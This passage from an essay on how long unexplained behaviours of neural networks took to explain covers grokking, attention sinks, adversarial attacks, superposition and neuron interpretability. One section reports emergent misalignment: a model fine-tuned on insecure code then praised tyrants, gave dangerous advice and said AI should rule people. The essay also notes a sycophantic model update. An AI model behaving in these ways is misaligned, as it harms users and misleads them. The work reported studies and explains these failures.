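Knowing the algorithm let the researchers track its development. They took copies of the network saved at different points in training, removed the five frequencies, and measured how much worse each copy did on its own training examples. Removing the frequencies should barely affect a copy that relied only on memorisation. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the circles, but its test results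 stayed poor. They improved abruptly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

So the process behind the sudden jump was gradual, but Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Why does the network generalise so late?

Researchers had proposed several explanations by mid-2022. One was that training moves randomly among the solutions that fit the data until it reaches one that generalises. Another was that occasional spikes in the loss lead to generalisation.

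Liu, Michaud and Tegmark tested a different idea in *Omnigrok* (October 2022), 17 months after the first report. Their idea was based on a network's weight norm, a measure of the overall size of its parameters. Networks with a large norm can fit the training data while doing badly on the test data, and weight decay reduces the norm slowly. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on purpose in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks.

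In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked why a network would replace a memorised solution that already works. They proposed that the general solution is more efficient, meaning that it gives equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Suppose memorising needs one unit of weight per training example, and the general solution needs 1,000 units however many examples there are. Weight decay then favours the general solution when there are 4,000 examples, but favours memorising when there are 400. The network groks if the general solution is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

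This account led to predictions that nobody had thought to test. If a network has grokked on a large dataset and then trains on a small part of it, it should go back to memorising. The team found that it did, and called this "ungrokking". Near the break-even dataset size, a network should end up somewhere in between, and they found one that levelled off at 83 per cent on the test data. A false account seems unlikely to have predicted either result, so this is some of the best evidence in the debate. However, the account rests on the assumption that the general solution is slower to learn, and gives no estimate of how much slower.

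The explanation also relies on weight decay, but in the original report, Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for their most famous example, the division table. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the general name for methods that discourage complicated solutions.

In January 2025, almost four years after the first report of grokking, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) still described it as unclear why generalisation is delayed and why it often fails without regularisation. The team traced the failures to rounding. A network without regularisation keeps increasing the score of the right answer, but computers store numbers with limited precision. With two possible answers and ordinary 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds the right answer's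 probability to exactly 1 once its score leads by about 17. The measured loss is then zero, and the network has nothing left to learn from. When the team changed the calculation to avoid this, networks grokked without regularisation.

Rounding explains why some networks never grok, but something else must cause the delay in those that do. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, offer one possible cause in a model simple enough to solve on paper. In a typical run, each of 400 training examples has one weak feature that always reveals the right answer and 360 strong features that are pure noise. With so many noise features, the model quickly finds a combination that happens to fit most of the training answers. It learns the informative feature much more slowly, in a time roughly inversely proportional to the feature's strength. The model groks even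 without weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents grokking.

Others have kept working on the weight norm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a formula for regularised training in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorised and general solutions. Forecasts made with this formula at the moment of memorisation were off by 35 per cent on average.

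Three months later the same group intervened on the norm directly. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first noted the norm at which their networks normally grok. They then retrained the networks, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks grokked at whatever norm the team imposed, but at higher norms they took exponentially longer:

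time to grok ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

Here ρ is the norm as a multiple of its usual value. Holding it 10 per cent higher roughly doubles the wait. In a small attention model the exponent was 15 instead of 7.5, so the same change makes the wait about four and a half times as long. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterwards, made little difference because training soon restored the norm.

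This careful test shows that the norm controls the timing in these networks. It is less clear how far the result extends. Truong and colleagues found that LayerNorm, a standard component that rescales activations, changes the effect and that the delay at high norms only partly carried over to another task. They also cite work in which networks grokked while their norm was rising.

These results conflict less if "grokking" names several processes that produce the same curve. Gning and Dohmatob make this point about their own model, where starting values, faint signals, weight decay and the amount of data can all produce similar curves through different mechanisms. If so, late generalisation may have no single explanation, and researchers still haven't agreed on one more than five years after the first report.

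### A second way to add

The algorithm was less settled than it had looked. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks much like Nanda's to add modulo 59. In some networks, they switched off the part of attention that lets a network multiply two signals, an operation the trigonometric identities require, but these networks still learned to add.

The networks seemed to add by averaging. In the clock example, the halfway point between 10 (at 300°) and 5 (at 150°) is (−0.18, −0.18), which lies at 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, one full turn plus 90°, which is 3 again. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza because the network works out which slice of the disc contains the halfway point. They called Nanda's algorithm the Clock.

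Averaging fails when the two points lie exactly opposite each other, as they do for 10 + 4, because the halfway point is then the centre of the circle and carries no information about the answer. The researchers could therefore predict which sums such a network would get wrong if they left it only one circle. It did fail on sums of that kind, and its overall accuracy dropped to 32.8 per cent, from 91.4 per cent with three circles. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

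The team then trained many one-layer networks on the same task, with different widths and amounts of attention. Among those that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent stored the numbers on circles, by the team's rather strict standard. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. So neither the Clock nor the Pizza explained how most of these networks did the task.

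Even the Pizza account was incomplete. Zhong and colleagues checked the network's output for every possible input and confirmed that the network doubles the angle. How this layer does so remained unexplained until *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), which describes the layer as approximating an integral.

Later work disputes that there are two algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract procedure covers both. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied whole groups of neurons at once in trained models that Zhong's team had published. In both the Clock model and the Pizza model, the numbers entering the hidden layer formed the same filled disc, the pattern that averaging produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory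 but doesn't occur naturally.

If they are right, the circles and the final scoring in Nanda's account still hold, but the step between them does not. Nanda's ablations would probably have given the same results either way, because both algorithms carry information about a + b at the same few frequencies, and blocking that information breaks both. However, Zhong's team did measure clear differences between the models. In the Pizza model, for example, the size of the winning score depended strongly on how far apart the two numbers were. The remaining disagreement is partly about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms.

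Multiplication took longer still to explain. Power and colleagues had pointed out in January 2022 that multiplication modulo a prime can be treated as addition, because every number except 0 is a power of one base number and multiplying powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Networks grokked multiplication readily, but researchers who looked for a few clean frequencies found all of them mixed together. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had used a frequency analysis suited to addition. When the numbers are ordered by their exponents, a few frequencies stand out and show that the network is adding exponents. This explanation came more than four years after Power and colleagues published the fact it relies on.

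### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an anomaly in much larger models. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. Afterwards, the model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice and said AI should rule people. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

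In the same report, the team kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Models trained on this version didn't turn nasty, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. What the examples imply about the assistant's intentions also seems to matter. This tested explanation of part of the training cause was published with the surprise itself, so the time lag was zero.

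An explanation of the mechanism came four months later, in June 2025, when OpenAI published an analysis based on a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers looked for features that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was normally active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples was enough to bring it back to normal.

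In the same month, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied an open model, Qwen2.5-14B. They extracted a direction associated with misalignment from the activations of one misaligned version. Removing that direction from other versions, including some trained on different harmful data, largely eliminated their misaligned answers. Two groups had now reached similar explanations using different methods and models, which is stronger support than most explanations of anomalies get.

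In July 2025, members of the second group suggested that lessons in bad code strengthen a general persona, rather than teaching the model just to write bad code, because being bad in general is the easier solution for training to find. They had to add an extra penalty to make a model misbehave only on the narrow topic, and the general solution fitted the data more efficiently. This resembles Varma's explanation of grokking.

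Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions in another way, by varying the learning schedule. They hoped training would settle on a version that fitted the harmful examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong case of one. They also investigated why a misaligned model answers some questions badly and others normally. Activations on the evaluation questions, recorded *before* the harmful fine-tuning, helped to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

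This suggests that the original model partly determines where the damage will appear. The evidence is a prediction rather than an intervention, so it doesn't show what in the original model is responsible. Zhang and colleagues also found that the fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated questions. That fits the idea of a shared direction, but it doesn't explain why the two kinds of prompt are linked.

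### Attention sinks

An attention head in a language model divides its attention among tokens, and a function called softmax makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. A head that attends to surnames must therefore attend to something else when the text contains no surname. In many models, such heads then put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is.

In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues reported that many attention heads in BERT, an early language model from Google, attended mainly to the marker that separates sentences. They guessed that a head does this when it has nothing useful to add. In June 2023, a group at Qualcomm tested a similar idea by training models whose heads had another way to add nothing. These models largely lacked the extreme activations that normally accompany this attention pattern.

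The name "attention sink" came in September 2023, when Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues were trying to make models handle very long texts. When they discarded the oldest tokens to save memory, the models' output became much worse, but keeping the first four tokens was enough to prevent this. They chose the name because these tokens receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

This makes the time lag unusually hard to state. It is four years if BERT's markers and the first token in modern models are the same anomaly, but negative if we count from Xiao's report, which came after the explanation.

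Attention sinks usually come with massive activations. The same few entries in the list of numbers representing the first token grow to between 1,000 and 10,000 times the usual size. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), Sun and colleagues characterised these activations in 2024 and showed that they act as a fixed bias on attention. When the researchers gave a model separate parameters to provide this bias, massive activations did not form.

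*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how enormous activations lead to attention sinks. A few feed-forward blocks in the early layers, which process each token separately, strongly amplify one direction. Tokens whose activations point in that direction acquire a few enormous values, which later layers carry along. Before each attention step, the model rescales every token's activations to a standard size. In these tokens, rescaling shrinks all the other values to almost nothing, so the tokens become nearly identical whatever words they represent. Heads can then learn to recognise this constant pattern and attend to it by default.

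### Which comes first, the activation or the sink?

On this account, massive activations cause the sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also argues this, and traces both the activations and the sinks to a single layer in each model. It rejects the older view that sinks are a by-product of softmax.

One intervention supports the causal claim but also shows its limits. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, a single number at the first token determines whether massive activations appear. The number is normally 8.81, and the first token receives 89 per cent of all attention on average in the next block. Setting the number to −7.5 or lower eliminates the massive activations and reduces the first token's share to about 46 per cent.

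Nearly half the attention still goes to the first token, compared with about 5 per cent on average if attention were spread evenly over a text of 100 tokens. (The even share is more than 1 per cent because early tokens have few others to attend to.) So in this model massive activations account for about half of the sink, and something else must maintain the rest.

Other evidence also separates massive activations from attention sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* mentions an experiment in which researchers weakened part of the training signal, and massive activations shrank while the sinks persisted. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator* (2026) compares the layers where each first appears. Massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and one layer before it in Pythia, another open model, while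 in Llama both appear at the same layer. The paper concludes that which one causes the other depends on the model's architecture.

Researchers also disagree about what the sink is for. Xiao proposed that surplus attention has to go somewhere. In 2025, Federico Barbero and colleagues proposed that attending to a nearly empty first token slows the mixing of information between tokens. Every attention step adds to this mixing, and after dozens of layers the tokens could become too similar to tell apart. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that removing the sink will do harm. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that removing it consistently made a model worse, but weakening it moderately made the model better. If the sink were purely useful, weakening it shouldn't help, so neither explanation seems complete.

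### Why repeating a word breaks a model

The work on sinks helped explain a seemingly unrelated anomaly. In November 2023, researchers reported that ChatGPT, when told to repeat one word indefinitely, eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. They suspected that, to the model, a long repetition resembles the start of a new document.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) connected the breakdown to attention sinks 16 months later. A model has to detect the first token to treat it as a sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention head's output there contains only that token's own signal. The output at a later token is normally a mixture, say 60 per cent its own signal and 40 per cent that of earlier tokens. But if all the tokens are the same word, their signals are identical, and mixing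 them gives the same output as at the first token. The model can't tell the difference, so it treats many of the repeated words as sinks, and its attention goes wrong.

This also suggests why the repetition has to be long. Suppose the text begins with a different token and a head spreads its attention evenly. That first token still contributes 9 per cent of the mixture after 10 repetitions, but only 0.1 per cent after 1,000.

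The researchers identified the circuit that creates the sink and showed that long repetitions disrupt it, as do some sequences without repetition. They tested this explanation by making a small, targeted change to the model, which fixed the problem and left general performance intact. They could do this because open models share the weakness. They could not look inside ChatGPT, where the breakdown first attracted attention, so for that model the explanation is an inference from similar ones. A misfiring first-token detector also explains only why the model strays from its task, not which passage of its training data it will produce next.

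## Which anomalies stayed open or were reopened?

Researchers have argued about grokking for five years and about adversarial examples for more than ten. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Researchers have tested several explanations, and each accounts for part of the effect.

One neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve circuit, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, one of the people who had made the neuron famous said they had misinterpreted it. Much of the field had thought for several years that it knew why the neuron responded to both.

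### Adversarial examples

In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make good image classifiers fail almost at will. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. With changes too small to see, they got a network to classify a school bus as an ostrich. The altered images often fooled other networks too, even ones trained on different pictures, so a quirk of one network couldn't be the whole cause. (People who worked on spam filters had studied related tricks since at least 2004, so even this start date is a convention.)

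A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed that the cause was simple arithmetic. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker shifts every input by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then changes by

change = ε × n × m

where m is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the sum changes by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by about 0.03, which is why a network can cope with noise and still be vulnerable to an attack.

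Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not linear, are close to linear over short distances. If so, an attacker should be able to skip the long search and take a single step, moving every pixel in whichever direction increases the loss. They tried this with a fairly large step on images of handwritten digits. A network that normally misread about 1 per cent of the digits misread 89.4 per cent of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Also training the network on images altered this way cut its error rate on them to 17.9 per cent.

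That was a successful test, but a later experiment showed its limits. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks against small colour photographs. It correctly classified 95.1 per cent of images attacked in one step, but none when the attacker took several smaller steps and recalculated the direction each time. In a truly linear network the direction never changes, so recalculating it would not help the attacker.

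The linear account also takes the weights as given. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn similar weights, but this doesn't explain why they would all learn weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

### Are the invisible patterns useful?

In May 2019 Andrew Ilyas, Madry and colleagues answered that networks learn these patterns because the patterns help classify images. They called any number f(x) computed from an image x a "feature". With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful on the original images but not after the attack.

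In their main experiment, they took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it imperceptibly until an existing classifier labelled it a cat, and then gave it the label "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Then they trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The network trained on invisibly altered, relabelled pictures classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a stricter version, each class received the label of the next class on the list, so all the dogs were labelled as frogs. A network that relied on what people see in the pictures would then do worse than guessing, but this one still got 43.7 per cent right. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that holds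 for ordinary photographs. This also explains why an attack designed for one network can fool another, because different networks learn the same useful patterns from similar data.

The non-robust features account doesn't explain every adversarial attack. A few months later, Preetum Nakkiran replied with adversarial examples that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others. A new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary photographs, so some adversarial examples are just faults. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that non-robust features lost much of their usefulness when networks learned in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. The features may therefore depend as much on the training task as on the pictures. The account also defines a non-robust feature only by how it behaves under attack, which doesn't tell us what the network is detecting.

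### Two neurons, five concepts

Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in toy networks in September 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea to general readers using an example of two neurons that hold five concepts.

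On a graph whose axes are the activations of neurons A and B, each concept has its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. Later layers detect a concept by measuring how far the current activations extend in its direction.

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading when only a cat is present | Reading when a cat and a bridge are present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
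| Bridge | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Violin | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| Snow | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

If later layers ignore readings below 0.4, the network detects the cat correctly. When a cat and a bridge appear together, it misses both and detects a car that isn't there. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to study. For example, neuron B responds to both cars and bridges, and a researcher would waste time looking for what they have in common.

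An attacker can exploit the overlap between features. A faint trace of cat plus a faint trace of bridge raises the reading for "car", and with thousands of features the attacker can add many traces, each too faint to notice. In the toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition emerged.

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis extended this argument in August 2025. In toy networks, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition. Training the network to resist attacks reduced superposition by their measure, but that doesn't establish that superposition had caused the weakness. Two months later, Edward Stevinson and colleagues used the arrangement of features to predict which attacks would work, mostly in artificial settings but also in a small vision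 model.

Almost twelve years after Szegedy's report, Gorton and Lewis wrote that researchers still had no consensus on the mechanism, and neither paper settled the matter. Defences have improved without an agreed explanation. In 2017, Madry's best network got 45.8 per cent of photographs right under attack. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent on the same photographs, largely by using more computing power and more artificial training data.

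### The cat and car neuron

Szegedy's 2013 report also made the less noticed claim that single neurons in the upper layers were no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. In *Zoom In*, however, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that, in their experience, neurons that looked mysterious at first usually had a simple explanation. They made an exception for neurons they called polysemantic, which respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

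The 2022 experiments showed that superposition can happen in toy networks. Superposition seemed to explain neurons like 4e:55, but the experiments did not test whether it had happened there.

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it hadn't, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He had looked at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, but this time he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show, and his answer was a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, which detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

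A plausible explanation of 4e:55 still needs testing. Sharkey and colleagues warn that plausible stories can be told about arbitrary directions, and the risk is considerable here because pointed outlines are common and people are good at finding likenesses. The obvious test is to show the neuron a V with no animal or vehicle in it, and a cat's face with a rounded outline. The claim has also become more modest. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports a 30 October revision in which Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V in common.

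Cammarata's evidence about the network as a whole is stronger. He retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says 99 to 100 per cent are in the new version. If the network had mixed concepts because it was short of neurons, these improvements shouldn't have helped. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for all kinds of car, and he saw no sign that they combined unrelated concepts in one neuron.

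This is closer to an intervention test than anything in the superposition account of InceptionV1, but it depends on someone judging which neurons are "easily interpretable", and the person judging had a hypothesis to defend.

Cammarata also withdrew an older piece of evidence. *Zoom In* had shown a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons so that later neurons could put it back together. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit of the same form.

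He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition, meaning that a neuron acquires related offshoots as training goes on. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on "pr", on some scrambled-looking web addresses and on Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found more words with "pr".

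### From 1.7 per cent to 90 per cent

The figures that travelled furthest concern language models.

| Figure | Model | What he counted | What had to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons, of 307,200 | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neurons, in a random sample of 500 | One main meaning |
| Roughly 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

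The blogger thezvi, who thinks well of the essay, points out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. The figures for GPT-2 XL at least describe the same model, and a sample of 500 is large enough to put the 70 per cent within about four percentage points, but the criteria differ. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activity from that explanation alone. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail if GPT-4 explained it badly or predicted its activity badly. Having "one main meaning" is probably an easier standard to meet.

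The 70 and 90 per cent figures come from different models and count different units. Neurons in Qwen3-32B can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have two clean poles, and some of those detect two unrelated things.

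Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as "one thing". He says he kept a rough number because early readers felt lost without it.

### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who worked on grokking and leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he found its definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

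Cammarata's examples include a neuron for feeling vindicated when a cheap purchase turns out better than the expensive one. With descriptions that detailed, it's hard to know what would count as a failure. He answers that the number of meanings matters less than why they share a neuron. If the meanings are related, the network may treat them as similar, and the researcher can list two or three. In the samples he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of strong activations are free of arbitrary mixing. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that monosemanticity, the property of having one meaning, is "almost the wrong question", because a neuron often serves to let some information through and block the rest. That may be right, but it fits poorly with a headline figure that counts meanings.

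Nanda also objects, in the Hindustan Times, that neurons work in combination. A neuron for pointed objects is harmless by itself, but together with one for socks it could be part of a plan to take over the world. The number of possible combinations supports his objection. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 46 billion pairs in which a neuron in one layer could influence one in a later layer, not counting groups of three.

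*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports criticism from two more people. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly true, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how the network uses them.

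In the essay, Cammarata responds to this mainly with a prediction. He expects each explained neuron to limit the possible explanations of its neighbours, so that the work gets easier as it proceeds, with AI agents doing much of it. He calls the idea that this work might be most of what the field needs "highly speculative".

### The first tests

Goodfire published its technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026). The paper reports that neurons in language models are sparse (few matter for any one token), that short descriptions fit them, and that one can predict when they will fire. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons, about 7.8 per cent, in the tested parts of a Qwen model raised the loss by 2.9 per cent.

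A test from outside the company followed on 23 November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output, and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

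This supports Cammarata's general view, and comes from people with no stake in his essay. It doesn't confirm his figure of 90 per cent, which is for poles rather than occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, but a researcher would still have to find them all.

The sparsity result generalises less well. The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) noted in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire's figures all came from one model, and repeated the measurement on 23. With the same permitted rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token and the largest 21.5 per cent. But because the largest has many more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Bigger models may have neurons that are easier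 to name, as Cammarata says, but following a single prediction means reading more of those neurons.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition still appears in a different part of the model, the vectors that represent tokens. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work on these vectors in models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Tens of thousands of tokens have to fit into a few thousand dimensions, and their vectors overlap by about as much as the theory predicts.

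If he is right that image classifiers don't pack unrelated concepts into shared neurons, one of the main explanations of their vulnerability to adversarial examples loses much of its basis. Lewis, who argued for that explanation in 2025, also co-wrote Goodfire's November paper.

### Which date should the record give?

Each of these anomalies has several possible dates of explanation.

| Anomaly | Event | Time since first report |
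|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples (December 2013) | Linear account passes a test (December 2014) | 1 year |
| | Non-robust features pass a test (May 2019) | 5 years 5 months |
| | Still no consensus (August 2025) | 11 years 8 months |
| Cat and car neuron (March 2020) | Superposition studied in toy networks (September 2022) | 2 years 6 months |
| | V shape proposed (October 2026) | 6 years 7 months |

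The time lag for adversarial examples is therefore one year, but the puzzle was not over by then. The explanation passed its test but was partial, and later explanations added to it without replacing it.

Nobody had shown that superposition caused the neuron's behaviour, so a strict record would have kept the case open. But a researcher listing explained anomalies in 2023 would quite likely have included it, with a lag of two and a half years. (Hyperdimensional dates the neuron's discovery to 2017, which would add more than two years to every figure.) Such a list therefore needs a compilation date, because some of its entries will later turn out to be wrong.

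Reopening an anomaly can also show that its explanation was published earlier than thought. Cammarata says that recursive generalization first appeared in 2021, in a subsection he calls forgotten, in a paper he had worked on. If he is right, the correct hypothesis was public a year after *Zoom In* and before the toy experiments on superposition, and researchers then favored a different one for five years.

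All of this was discovered only because he re-examined a neuron that most people considered settled. Famous examples are re-examined more often than obscure ones, so the number of known reversals is a poor guide to how many other accepted explanations are wrong.

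## What is the typical delay once unsolved cases are counted?

Six of the nine anomalies in this table have a tested explanation. The other three are still open, and a fair estimate of the typical delay has to include them.

| Anomaly | First report | First hypothesis | First tested explanation | Means used | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | By December 2014 | December 2014 | One-step attacks; retraining on altered images | No agreed mechanism at last count (August 2025) |
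| Attention sinks | June 2019 | June 2019 | June 2023 | Retraining with changed attention | Purpose disputed |
| Cat and car neuron | March 2020 | March 2020 | None | Toy networks; reading example images | Open; main hypothesis challenged |
| Grokking | May 2021 | By January 2022 | October 2022 | Retraining with different weight norms | Cause of the delay disputed |
| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | February 2023 | May 2024 | Training counts; comparing models | Cause accepted; particular replies unexplained |
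| Repeated-word breakdown | November 2023 | November 2023 | March 2025 | Ablation; a targeted repair | Explained in open models |
| Emergent misalignment | February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Retraining on reframed data | Reason for its breadth contested |
| Flattering update | April 2025 | April 2025 | None | Restoring the old version | Open; no single change isolated |
| Goblins | November 2025 | April 2026 | None | Usage logs; reward scores | Open; no retraining result |

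Some of these entries depend on a judgement. OpenAI published explanations of the flattery and the goblins, but both count as open here because testing a training cause requires changing the data or the reward and retraining. OpenAI instead restored an older model in response to the flattery and retired a personality in response to the goblins. It was also unsure how much each earlier change had contributed to the flattery. For example, it had seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

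Glitch tokens count as explained, although Land and Bartolo compared existing models and didn't retrain any. The date used for grokking is that of the paper by Liu and colleagues, who could both produce and remove the late generalisation. The account of how a network adds came out two months earlier, but it doesn't explain why the network learns to add so late.

### Why the solved cases give too short a delay

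The six solved cases took 0, 12, 15, 16, 17 and 48 months, with a mean of 18 months and a median of 15.5. Both averages exclude the cat and car neuron, which has been unsolved for 81 months.

Averaging the ages at death of people born in 1990 would be the same kind of mistake. The average would be below 37, because everyone born that year who will live longer is still alive. Similarly, an anomaly first reported in December 2025 can be among the cases solved by December 2026 only if explaining it took a year or less.

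The goblins have gone 13 months without a tested explanation, which is already longer than adversarial examples took. Leaving them out would lose that information, but recording their delay as 13 months would understate it, because the test still hasn't happened.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. Applied to anomalies, it estimates S(t), the share that are still unexplained t months after the first report:

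S(t) = product, over event times up to t, of (1 − d/n)

An event is the explanation of an anomaly. For each event time, d is the number of anomalies explained at that time, and n is the number still open just before it.

At zero months, nine anomalies are open and researchers explain one, so S is 8/9, or 0.89. At 12 months, eight are open and researchers explain one more, so S falls to 7/8 of 0.89, or 0.78. The goblins drop out at 13 months because they are still unexplained in December 2026, when the data end. This doesn't change S, but it reduces n, so each later explanation lowers S by a larger fraction.

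| Months since first report | What happens | n | d | 1 − d/n | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
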